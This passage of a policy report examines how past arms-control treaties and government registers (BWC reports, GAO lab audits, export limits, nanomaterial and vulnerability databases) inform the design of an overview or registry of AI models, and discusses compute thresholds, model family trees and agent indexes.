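In August 2025, the official responsible for the reports told delegates that a record 113 states, about 60% of members, had submitted one for 2024 (United Nations, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group*, 2025). Another 102 reports had arrived so far in 2025, 14 more than at the same point a year before. The number of states that had never reported had fallen from 62 in 2020 to 35. The UN had run 55 training sessions since 2022, many for countries that had never filled in the forms, and these seem to have helped.

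More reports have not necessarily meant more knowledge. About 65% of the reports in 2025 were open only to other governments, many of which do not read them. In a poll of about 60 national officials who work on the reports, 29% said they never looked at another country's, 30% hardly ever did, and only 7% did so regularly. The BWC Implementation Support Unit has no mandate to analyse the reports and no budget to translate them. Until 2006 the UN bound them, untranslated, into a single document, typically over 1,000 pages long. *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, also found low participation, doubts about completeness and little analysis.

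Asking countries for more information might not help. At the 2025 talks, reported in CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025), delegates pointed out that longer forms would provide more information but that fewer countries would probably complete them. Bhutan said the main obstacle was a lack of resources rather than political will. Perhaps for these reasons, states have not changed the forms substantially since 1991.

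The Soviet biological weapons programme is the clearest example of the harm of having no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to break it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected that the programme existed but learned its scale only when a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia admitted to the programme in 1992.

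Honest governments are also harmed, because they have no good way to clear themselves when accused. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of supporting weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories, which both the United States and Ukraine denied. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention met to consider the charge, but they had no inspectorate to send and could not agree on a conclusion.

One case suggests that inspectors can detect a hidden biological weapons programme by tracking its supplies. In the 1990s a UN commission with wide powers in Iraq found that the country had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrients used to grow bacteria in laboratories. That was far more than Iraqi hospitals needed, and about 17 tonnes were unaccounted for. Faced with this evidence, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents for weapons. A defection the next month led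 to much fuller disclosures.

The convention may have worked better than its lack of inspectors suggests. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) argues that biological weapons never spread as widely as many commentators feared, and gives the treaty much of the credit. The ban itself probably deserves that credit more than the yearly reports, which few officials read. Members are still negotiating over whether and how to add verification. By the end of their August 2026 session they had agreed on about 93% of a draft text, with one more week of talks due to begin on December 7. They work by consensus, so a single country can block agreement. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) describes how their annual meeting in December 2025 opened and closed on the same day after Russian objections.

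### How far the comparison with AI holds

Nuclear accounting does not work for model weights. If a thief copies a model, the developer still has the original, so the recorded stocks and shipments still match and the material unaccounted for is zero. The copy works as well as the original and costs almost nothing to make. In this respect weights are much more like a pathogen than plutonium, which is discouraging because the biological reports reveal so little.

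Computing hardware is a better match for nuclear material. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that hardware suits oversight because outsiders can detect it, measure it and deny access to it, and because very few companies can make the most advanced chips. Large data centres also use a lot of power and are hard to hide from satellites.

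*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system for checking how AI models are trained. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of a model's weights during training, and developers would keep enough records of each training run to prove to inspectors how it had produced those weights. Monitors would also track the supply of chips so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock. Without that last measure, inspectors would repeat the mistake made with Iraq, because they can't check snapshots from a data centre they don't know about.

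*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect unauthorized data centres or training runs. Some, such as satellite images and whistleblowers, don't need the suspected country's cooperation. Given what defectors revealed about Iraq and the Soviet Union, whistleblowers may deserve more attention than technical proposals usually give them.

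*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes that, with preparation, checking AI development that uses thousands of specialized chips need not be harder than problems nuclear arms control has already managed. The preparation is substantial, because inspectors would need ways to check hardware without exposing commercial or military secrets, and governments would need to set up an incomplete system early so that they could close its gaps quickly once they had the political will.

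Physics fixes how much plutonium a bomb needs, but the computing power needed for a given AI ability falls as training methods improve, so even a perfect count of chips would become a less accurate guide to what developers can build. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the computing power needed falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 1,100 in two years and 120 in four. The equivalent for plutonium would be the significant quantity shrinking from 8 kg to about 100 g in four years. A chip count also doesn't show which abilities a model has, and running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it did.

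Some authors, such as Horowitz (2018) in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, see AI as more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than like a weapon. If they are right, a full account of AI capabilities is about as realistic as a full account of what people can do with engines. This seems to me a strong objection to tracking every use of AI, but a weaker one to tracking particular dangerous abilities. The chemical industry is equally general, and the Chemical Weapons Convention deals with it by picking out the small part that matters most for weapons.

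In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that governments cannot keep powerful AI from spreading, because the knowledge is already widespread and the costs keep falling, and that trying to do so would leave society more fragile. They object to control, but they favour collecting more evidence about how people use AI and how it fails. Nearly all of their argument is compatible with tracking which AI systems exist. However, the falling costs that they say make control unworkable also make it harder to keep a complete list.

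The treaties also differ from an AI overview in what can be measured, which both supporters and critics of the comparison tend to overlook. Treaty inspectors count ingredients and sites and infer what a country could do with them. The IAEA, for example, does not test bombs. AI testers have the advantage of being able to measure a model's abilities directly if they have access to it, but it is hard for them to know which models they are missing.

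The IAEA reports separately on what a state has declared and on whether anything is missing. An AI overview could do the same for developers. It would report whether the models a developer listed exist and perform as described, and separately whether a search had found any unlisted models. That search would compare the developer's chips, power use and staff accounts with its list. At present, an overview could make the first finding for many public models, but could rule out unlisted models in this way for almost no developers.

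## How governments have listed laboratories, technologies and products

Governments also keep domestic lists of dual-use capabilities, for which they need no treaty and can require registration. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Model Registries* that registering frontier models would be ordinary practice, citing American registers of food facilities, medical devices, nuclear sources and dangerous pathogens, and the European Union's register of chemicals. They mostly describe what the rules require. Auditors have examined what some government lists contained and who used them, and their findings are less encouraging.

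Much of this evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress.

### High-containment laboratories

Biologists grade laboratories by biosafety level (BSL), from 1 to 4. BSL-3 laboratories handle agents that can cause serious or fatal disease, such as anthrax bacteria. BSL-4 laboratories handle the most dangerous agents, such as the Ebola virus. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the US government spent about $1 billion a year on new biodefence research, and federal agencies, states, universities and companies all built laboratories at these two levels, each deciding for itself what it needed. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) reports that auditors asked 12 federal departments and agencies involved with these laboratories about oversight, and all 12 said they were not responsible for tracking all of the laboratories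 and did not know how many there were.

The government did have a partial register. Anyone holding a "select agent", a pathogen or toxin on an official list, had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture. The number of BSL-3 laboratories registered with the CDC rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. Late registration may explain some of that rise, since full registration had become compulsory only in November 2003.

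Whether a laboratory had to register depended on the pathogens it handled, so a fully equipped laboratory could stay off the register. West Nile virus, for example, requires BSL-3 precautions but was not a select agent. Many owners built to BSL-3 standard in case they needed it later and did less dangerous work in the meantime. CDC officials believed they knew of every BSL-4 laboratory, reasoning that nobody would pay for one without planning to use select agents. But GAO pointed to a new state laboratory in Richmond, Virginia, that would not have to register if it worked only with harmless substitutes and inactivated samples.

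Intelligence officials told GAO they wanted the full number of laboratories because, after another anthrax attack, they would need to identify every place where someone could have prepared the material. That would include unregistered laboratories, since a scientist could easily carry a small sample there from a registered one and grow it. Each registered laboratory assessed its own risk, but no one assessed the combined risk, and no agency was responsible for determining how it changed as the number of laboratories grew.

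GAO recommended that the National Security Advisor name a single body to evaluate the laboratories across government, including their number and combined risk. White House security staff replied that this was "not in the best interests of U.S. national security", and GAO eventually closed the recommendation as not implemented. The White House science office called such an assessment unnecessarily broad and cumbersome, and preferred periodic reviews of biodefence research needs. That is a reasonable way to save effort, but reviewers still need to know how many laboratories the country has to judge whether it has enough.

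GAO's follow-up report, *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013), showed that without a complete count, two parts of the same government could not agree on whether the number of laboratories was growing. GAO said it still was, and the science office denied that there had been an expansion. In reply, GAO could cite only the number of registered laboratories, which had reached 1,495 in 2010, and it admitted that this was an incomplete picture.

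Outsiders have since done some of the counting. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* identifies 69 BSL-4 laboratories in 27 countries, with 51 operating, 3 under construction and 15 planned. The same project had found 59 in 2021. The researchers merged earlier lists, read institutions' websites and publications, searched for further reports, wrote to the laboratories, and asked outside experts to check the result. This method works fairly well for BSL-4 laboratories because they are few, expensive and often in the news.

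BSL-3 laboratories are much harder to find this way. *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, searched about two million English-language articles for signs of BSL-3 work. Laboratories that diagnose patients and publish nothing are unlikely to appear in its results.

Independent counts also disagree. Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues (2026), in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, cite worldwide totals of 110, 69 and 43 BSL-4 laboratories. They find the gaps worrying and note that no comprehensive international registry exists. For the United States around 2008 they cite totals of 12, 11 and 5, but most of that gap comes from definitions. The 12 included three laboratories under construction and two unconfirmed ones, and the 11 included four under construction, which leaves seven in each case. GAO's five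 were institutions, and an institution can have several laboratories. GAO warned that the total depended on whether one counted sites or rooms, and thought floor space would be a better measure.

An AI overview therefore needs an owner responsible for knowing the total, including the systems that no existing regulator covers. Anyone with the authority to survey government agencies can easily check whether such an owner exists by asking GAO's two questions. The CDC's own figures also show that inspection staff can fall behind the number of registered laboratories. The agency had 25 inspectors for 415 registered BSL-3 laboratories in 2004 and 28 for 1,362 in 2008, so the number of laboratories per inspector rose from about 17 to 49.

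### The Pentagon's list of critical technologies

A 1979 law required the US Department of Defense to compile the Militarily Critical Technologies List, which was to identify American technologies that would significantly advance another country's military systems if exported. Officials were supposed to use the list, first published in 1980, to decide which exports needed a licence. It grew to more than 500 datasheets in 20 sections. Each datasheet described one type of technology and gave the performance level at which experts from government, industry and universities considered it militarily critical.

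GAO's *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013) describes how the list fell out of date, was revived, and fell out of date again. After GAO criticized the list in 2006, the department doubled its budget to $4 million a year and made it searchable. In 2008 the department ordered that every section be updated every two years instead of every four. Experts updated 15 of the 20 sections in 2009. Then the department cut the budget to about $1.5 million, and in 2011 it disbanded the expert groups and stopped the updates. It took the public version offline and posted a notice on the restricted version that it was no longer meant to support decisions. By the time of GAO's report, none of the sections met the two-year rule. A companion list of emerging technologies was in worse condition, with biology sections that nobody had updated since 1999.

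Lack of money was the immediate cause, but long before that, the export officials for whom Congress had created the list were not using it. The Commerce Department had complained by 1982 that the list was too vague to help with licensing decisions, and it was making much the same complaint 30 years later. The Pentagon's export-control office had orders to consult the list but relied instead on its 50 engineers and their contacts, who heard about new products sooner. Officials at Commerce and the State Department said that losing the updates had not hampered their work.

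This could suggest that a good network of experts is better than a list, but an official from the list's programme argued that informal consultation leaves no record for later analysis and may not produce the same answer twice. Other parts of the Pentagon had also come to depend on the list. Officials who protect weapons from tampering had built it into their software, and the Defense Security Service used its categories to analyse industrial espionage. When the updates stopped, the Service planned to write its own list, although it expected this to take staff away from other tasks.

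Export officials needed precise performance figures, which might have made parts of the list classified, while the Defense Security Service needed only broad categories. A single document for all users was probably going to disappoint some of them.

GAO recommended that the Defense Department decide what its users needed and then fund it. GAO reported in 2015 that the department had still not finished evaluating the list or the alternatives. A new Critical Programs and Technologies List followed in 2016, according to GAO. The defence authorization act for 2019 required the department to keep a list of critical technologies, according to GAO's *DOD Critical Technologies*, and this duty was much the same as one Congress had imposed 40 years earlier.

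Officials thought $4 million a year was about right in 2007, which gives a rough upkeep cost of at most $8,000 per datasheet. An AI overview would have to update its entries far more often than every two years, so its planners should work out how many entries the budget can keep current and list no more than that. Whittlestone and Clark's worry about measurements nobody in government had asked for also applies, since a list that its main users ignore is easy to cut.

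The share of sections past their update date and the number of decisions in the past year that drew on the list would both have shown the decline early. The second figure would have revealed a serious problem in 1982, almost 30 years before the updates stopped.

### Export limits for fast computers

In the 1990s American companies needed a licence to export computers above a certain speed to many countries. Regulators measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). GAO explained that a higher figure meant more raw computing power in principle, but did not show how well a machine would perform a particular task.

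In January 1996 the government stopped requiring licences for most exports of computers up to 2,000 MTOPS. The previous limit was 1,500. In about 50 countries that it considered more worrying, including China and Russia, it set a lower limit for military buyers than for civilian ones. By August 2000, GAO reported, the limit for countries like Russia and China had risen to 28,000 MTOPS. In January 2002 the president raised it from 85,000 to 190,000, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), making it almost seven times as high as in August 2000.

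As ordinary computers got faster, a fixed limit covered more of the machines that businesses bought for everyday work. IT World Canada's *GAO* reports that the administration raised the limit in 2002 because machines with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips were about to become widely available, and other countries would sell such computers if American companies did not. Buyers could also link many small computers into a cluster that rivalled a supercomputer. In theory, 15 machines of 2,000 MTOPS each provide 30,000 MTOPS, although slow connections between them would reduce the actual performance.

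GAO had already found in December 2000 that clustering made the controls ineffective and that MTOPS was an outdated and invalid measure. It still judged that the government had not adequately justified the 2002 increase. These positions are consistent, because if buyers can get round a limit by linking small machines, that is a reason to change how the control works, but it does not show that 190,000 MTOPS is a better limit than 85,000.

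The government had also said little about what the limits were for. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the 1996 change was based on a Stanford University study that lacked evidence for its claim that these computers had become uncontrollable. The study also had not assessed how countries of concern could use them for military purposes. When the government raised the limits again in July 1999, it called the computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable", but no law or regulation defined either term.

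Suppose a weapons calculation needed 5,000 MTOPS in 1996 (an invented figure). It would have needed about the same in 2002, when the limit was 190,000. Raising the limit with the market therefore weakened the control. By 2002 the government would have stopped controlling that calculation without ever having to say so, though stopping may have been sensible.

Higher limits also gave officials less information about buyers, because they had learned from licence applications who wanted a fast computer. The 1996 rules left exporters to decide whether a customer was military. *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* reports that, as a result, several computers were exported without a licence in 1997 to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China. Congress then required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling such machines to countries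 of concern.

That requirement separated the point at which a seller must notify the government from the point at which it must ask permission. An AI overview could likewise separate the threshold for reporting from the threshold for safeguards. The legal threshold for safeguards may have to rise as strong models become common, but a lower reporting threshold can stay the same so that officials still learn about the models above it. Whenever either threshold moves, the owner should record whether the danger has changed or only the number of models above the threshold.

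Presidents revised the limits more and more often, which was an early sign of trouble. They made four changes between 1993 and February 2000, then three more in under two years. Officials could also have calculated each year what it would cost to exceed the limit with parts that needed no licence. Once that cost was modest, they would have known that the limit no longer stopped a determined buyer.

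### Voluntary and compulsory registers of nanomaterials

Nanomaterials contain particles or structures so small, usually under 100 nanometres across, that they can behave differently from the same chemical in bulk. In January 2008 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to report on the nanomaterials they made, imported or used. Its Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program had a basic part, in which companies sent information they already held, and an in-depth part, in which they agreed to help produce new test data.

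In its interim report of January 2009, the EPA said that 29 companies and trade associations had sent information on 123 materials, and that four companies had joined the in-depth part. It estimated that the submissions left out about 90% of the different nanomaterials likely to be on sale. It also concluded that most companies were not inclined to test their materials voluntarily.

Companies were reluctant because participation required staff time, risked revealing something to competitors, and might draw a regulator's attention to a product that nobody had asked about, while they lost nothing by staying out. The low response to the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index suggests that the same incentives apply to AI developers. Companies that volunteer may also be more careful than the rest, so a voluntary list is incomplete and may also make the industry look better than it is.

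Since 2013, France has required anyone who makes, imports or distributes at least 100 grams of a nanomaterial in a year to declare in a national register what it is, how much they handled and what it is for. Those who fail to declare can be fined up to €3,000, plus €300 a day until they do. Companies and laboratories filed more than 3,400 declarations in the first year, covering about 500,000 tonnes, and more than 10,000 declarations in the second.

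These totals are not directly comparable with the EPA's 123 materials, because each French company in a supply chain files its own declaration for the same substance. Much of the tonnage is also carbon black, silica and other materials that industry has used for decades. Still, the difference in participation is too large for definitions to explain. The tripling in the second year also suggests that many companies missed the first deadline or did not know the rule applied to them, so even a compulsory register takes time to fill.

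Making declarations mandatory did less to improve their quality. ANSES, the French agency that runs the register, reviewed it in 2020 and found that much of the information about the particles' properties and uses was missing or unusable. A company could meet its legal duty with a poor declaration because the system accepted forms regardless of their quality. An AI registry would have the same weakness if developers could comply by filling in every field with vague answers.

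The EPA noticed its failure quickly. It compared its list with an outside source and published the gap within about a year. But it did not adopt a compulsory reporting rule until 2017, and that rule required only a single report from companies already making or processing the materials. Anyone who starts a voluntary AI registry could avoid such a delay by deciding in advance what share of known models it must cover by what date, and by having a compulsory rule ready if it falls short.

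### The National Vulnerability Database

The US National Vulnerability Database is one of the few registries that have trouble because they receive too many submissions. Researchers and software companies report security flaws through an international programme that gives each flaw an identification number. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the database, then adds a severity score, the type of weakness and a list of affected products in a standard format, a process it calls enrichment. Many security tools use the product list to check whether an organization is running the faulty software, so a flaw without this list can go unnoticed even though it has an entry.

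In February 2024 NIST abruptly cut back enrichment, citing the growing volume of reports and a change in support from other agencies. By May, the security company VulnCheck had counted 12,720 new flaws since the slowdown and found that more than 93% of them were still unanalysed. NIST hired a contractor and said it expected to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024, but it missed that date. In March 2025 NIST said it was again processing reports at its old speed, but reports had risen by 32% in 2024, so the backlog was still growing.

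NIST had planned to return to its earlier capacity, but it needed more than that. In 2025 it enriched nearly 42,000 flaws, more than in any previous year, while the reporting programme published about 48,000.

Reports of software flaws surged again in 2026, and in April NIST stopped trying to analyze every one. It now gives priority to three groups: flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in software that a 2021 executive order classed as critical. Every other flaw still gets an entry, but NIST does not schedule it for analysis. NIST also moved most of the existing backlog into this unscheduled category.

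There is a good case for this policy, because attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws and analyzing those promptly helps defenders more than analyzing every flaw late. The policy is weaker for new threats, because a flaw outside the two software groups becomes a priority only after someone has used it in an attack. Organizations that depend on obscure software may have to find another source of analysis or do it themselves.

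Reclassifying the backlog also makes it look smaller without anyone analysing any flaws. Someone who followed only the official queue could conclude that NIST had nearly caught up. The share of all entries, in any category, that have a severity score and a product list would be a more informative measure.

An AI overview could face the same problem if it covered agents and modified copies of open-weight models, which people can produce far faster than anyone can test them. Its owner would need to decide before the first surge which entries get a full analysis, and to mark the others as untested so that nobody mistakes a blank field for a low risk. The warning sign is that more entries arrive each week than staff complete. A few weeks of those figures in early 2024 would have been enough to reveal NIST's problem, and comparing them with the yearly growth in reports would have shown that the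 September deadline was unrealistic.

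## Deciding what to count, and finding it

Treaty inspectors count kilograms of plutonium and tonnes of chemicals. AI has no obvious equivalent, and the choice of unit could change the total considerably, as it did for high-containment laboratories. Anyone building an overview has to choose a unit, decide which developers must report, and then search for anything nobody reported.

### What one entry stands for

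| Unit | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The source of most abilities and, at the frontier, few enough to test | Tools, safeguards and changes between releases |
| Version | What a particular release can do | Tools and safeguards; updates the developer doesn't announce |
| AI system | What users actually get | Private systems; combinations nobody has tested |
| Agent | Software that acts with little supervision | Other uses of the same model; borderline cases |
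| Developer | Internal models, security and working practices | People who modify someone else's open-weight model |

Models are a sensible starting point because so much else depends on them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents and found that nearly all relied on three model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Someone who has tested those three families already knows something about most of the agents.

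A model family changes every few weeks, so an overview has to distinguish versions as well as families. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.8*, a page in its database of models, compares that version with one Anthropic had released six weeks earlier, in April 2026. The score rose only from 157 to 160 on Epoch AI's combined index of ability, but it rose from 32% to 56% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. A single entry for "Claude" would have hidden that jump. When Opus 4.8 came out, it ranked 4th of the 189 models that Epoch AI tracked, and it has since fallen to 21st of 240.

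Counting systems covers their tools and safeguards, but it needs many more entries. The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) limited the number by giving each named agent one entry, regardless of its release or the model it ran on. That was reasonable for 67 entries written by hand, but an agent can improve a great deal when its owner swaps in a better model, and the entry would look the same. The second edition has a similar problem with products such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, where one entry covers all the agents that customers build with the product.

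Agents are also hard to define. Casper and colleagues left out IBM's watsonx because it did not seem meaningfully more agentic than an ordinary chatbot. The second edition, a year later, included it, but the criteria had changed by then and the product may have changed too.

A registry can reasonably give each model version an entry, link it to its developer and model family, and add a separate entry for a system only when its tools, safeguards or permitted users change what someone could do with it. Entries are probably too broad if two competent testers get very different results for the same one, and they are too narrow if hundreds of them have the same results.

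### Training compute as a reporting threshold

A reporting threshold determines which developers must report. The most familiar thresholds are based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A big advantage of using compute is that developers can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

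In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan object that compute is a poor measure of danger, since no research had found that models trained with more than 10^26 operations were especially likely to cause a catastrophe. The bill's supporters had mostly meant the figure as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which owed its gains largely to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and to spending longer on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the threshold but beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding.

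The total is also hard to define. Developers restart failed training runs, use one model to write training data for another, and may in future let models keep learning after release. A law would have to specify which of these operations count. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that different states would count different operations, and that developers would use the ambiguity to stay just under the threshold.

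Better training methods cause a deeper problem, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate its size. They used scores from 38 tests to place models on a common scale of ability, and then assumed that

ability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k measures how much ability extra compute buys and b measures the quality of the training methods. To estimate k, they looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation share the same methods and data and differ in compute. This gave an average k of 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. For a fixed level of ability, the compute required therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), which is about six.

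At that rate, an ability that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 2.8 × 10^24 (10^26 / 6²) in two years. A threshold still set at 10^26 would then miss a model with that ability. Unlike the old limits on computer exports, which kept rising, a compute threshold meant to catch a fixed ability has to fall, by this estimate to a sixth of its value every year.

Sixfold is only a central estimate. The three Llama generations imply quite different values of k, and the results range from no improvement to 50-fold a year. After two years, the same ability could need anywhere from 4 × 10^22 to 10^26 operations. Ho and colleagues also assume that methods improve at the same rate for small and large training runs, but lacked the data to check this. A legislature that wrote a sixfold yearly reduction into law could easily be wrong in either direction.

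A threshold of 10^26 operations is clearly now too high, though, to catch everything at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discloses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He adds that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. A registry with this threshold would therefore have left out most of the year's Claude models if it relied on Anthropic's figures, and might have included some by mistake if it relied on outsiders' estimates.

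backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring compute, and notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Fable and Mythos, to have used more. That is a fair reading, and it would mean that the threshold still catches the very strongest models while missing some that are close behind.

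Once developers have disclosed their figures, the owner of an overview can check for this failure without confidential information. Each quarter, the owner lists the 20 highest-scoring public models and counts how many the threshold would have caught. If the number is falling, the threshold needs to change.

### Thresholds based on test results or use

An overview is meant to track what AI systems can do, and a threshold based on test results comes closer to that than one based on compute. A developer might have to report any model that completes a certain hacking task, for example, however little compute it used. But nobody knows the result until the model exists, and by then staff may already be using it. A model can also stay below the threshold because its testers didn't draw out its full abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that this gives developers an incentive not to look hard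 for dangerous abilities, since finding them brings legal duties. Outside testing would remove much of that incentive, but only for models the testers can access.

"Use" can mean what people do with a system or how many of them use it. A Texas bill, HB 1709, used the first meaning in 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect someone's access to jobs, loans or other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a business might have had to write an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. They also doubt that legislators can foresee the uses of general-purpose models, or that users can detect flaws that arose in training, such as deceptiveness.

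The number of users is easier to measure and matters for aggregate capability, but a threshold based on it would miss a powerful system with few users, such as Claude Mythos 5.

### The case for starting with companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law apply to developers. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier.

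Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking and medicine. American regulators mostly approve drugs one at a time, because a drug takes years to develop and its risks rarely change once it is on sale. They regulate many financial firms as a whole, because a failure inside a bank can quickly make a safe product dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, or use a model internally alongside other software in a way that creates new risks. A rule about individual models could miss all of these. Company spending also changes more slowly than training methods, and legislators find it easier to follow.

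The strongest argument for this approach, for an overview, is that a covered company could be required to list all its models, whatever their compute. That list would have included the Claude models below 10^26 operations.

The weakness of a spending threshold is that abilities get cheaper. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability costs $1 billion this year (an invented figure). If the cost falls sixfold a year, in line with compute, it will be about $28 million in two years, and a company could build such a model while spending far less than the threshold. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model might spend even less. This matters less to Ball and Ramakrishnan, who are concerned with new risks at the frontier, than to people compiling an overview, who also have to warn defenders when an ability spreads.

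They mention that a law could combine several triggers, which is probably the best choice for reporting. Large developers would list everything, and other developers would report any model that passed a set score on certain tests. Planned compute would serve as an early warning. Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that broad rules would spread regulators' attention too thinly, which is a serious objection to requiring safety plans from hundreds of companies but a weaker one to requiring a short form.

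### Tracing open-weight models through their families

Some developers will not report their models, and many people who modify open-weight models will not know about the rule. Anyone compiling an overview has to look for these models, and the obvious place to start is Hugging Face, the largest public website for sharing them. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) counted more than 1.5 million models there, with over 100,000 more added each month. By August 2025, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) had analysed 1.86 million.

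It is much easier to find the models than to find out what they are. According to Horwitz and colleagues, more than half have no description, and fewer than 15% report any accuracy figure. Searching the text doesn't help much. Tens of thousands of models on the site have learned to recognize the objects in ImageNet, a standard set of pictures that includes peacocks, but a search for "peacock" returned fewer than 100 results.

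Grouping models by ancestry makes the numbers more manageable. Most models on the site are modified copies of others. Their makers may have trained an existing model further (fine-tuning), stored its weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware (quantization), or combined the weights of two models (merging). Horwitz and colleagues propose a map that links each model to the models it came from. Fewer than 30% of models have a listed parent. The part of the map they show is built from these and covers about 63,000 models.

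Such a map would let testers estimate how many models perform by testing only some of them. In one family of 17,500 models descended from Mistral-7B, only 300 had a score on a test of truthfulness. Horwitz and colleagues estimated each remaining model's score by averaging the scores of its nearest relatives, and report that this predicted accuracy surprisingly well. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* also found that models in the same family resemble each other significantly.

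The method works worst for the models an overview most needs to find. If someone fine-tunes a copy of a model to remove its safeguards, or trains it on data about pathogens, an estimate based on the average of its relatives won't reflect the change. So a family tree is better for deciding what to test than for replacing tests. A tester could examine the original model thoroughly, then look for descendants that are popular or whose training data or description suggests a new ability.

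When nobody has named a model's parent, researchers can sometimes infer it. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) reconstructed a tree of more than 500 models from patterns in their weights. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) compared the fingerprints of 18 image models with their documented descent. The two agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. That is enough to suggest which models to investigate, but not to establish who copied whom.

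Hugging Face holds only what people choose to publish. Companies and laboratories keep many more models private, and anyone compiling an overview needs other methods to learn about those.

### How the AI Agent Index chooses its agents

No site lists agents the way Hugging Face lists models, so Staufer and colleagues had to search for them. They asked AI research tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for candidates, compared the results with existing lists, and consulted two experts on Chinese products. This produced 95 candidates, of which 30 met the criteria at the end of 2025.

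To be included, an agent had to show agency by working with little supervision, pursuing a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, changing something outside the conversation, and handling loosely worded instructions across a range of tasks. It also needed one sign of importance: at least 10,000 web searches, at least 20,000 stars (a kind of bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub, or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion, belonged to one of several industry groups, or had signed certain safety commitments. Finally, the public had to be able to use it for general purposes without writing software.

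These criteria suit an index of prominent products, but they leave out agents that companies use internally and agents built for a single field, such as coding or legal work. They would also exclude an agent built only for hacking. The number of entries fell from 67 in the first edition to 30 in the second because the criteria got stricter, even though the researchers found that new agents were appearing faster than before. An index can measure growth only if its compilers keep the criteria fixed, or apply both the old and the new ones for a year.

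The researchers collected 45 pieces of information about each agent from public sources and did not test the agents themselves. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 fields. The gaps were worst on safety, where 135 of 240 fields were empty. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments when invited to correct their entries.

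Watching for agents on the web is another way to find them, but the index suggests this would miss many. Only seven of its 30 agents have stable, published details that let a website recognize their traffic. Six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which let websites confirm where they came from.

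### Whether two lists name the same systems

Governments' lists of the AI they use offer a rare chance to compare independent searches of the same area. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, collected 8,368 records covering 72 countries. In an OECD survey they cite, 35 of 36 countries used AI somewhere in government, but only three required agencies to register it. Ten more kept voluntary lists.

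For a few countries, the researchers could compare a national list with an international one. They used names, organizations, web addresses and descriptions to find 490 pairs of records that might describe the same system, then checked each pair by hand and confirmed 81 as matches. The largest comparisons were with Public Sector Tech Watch, a list that covers many European countries.

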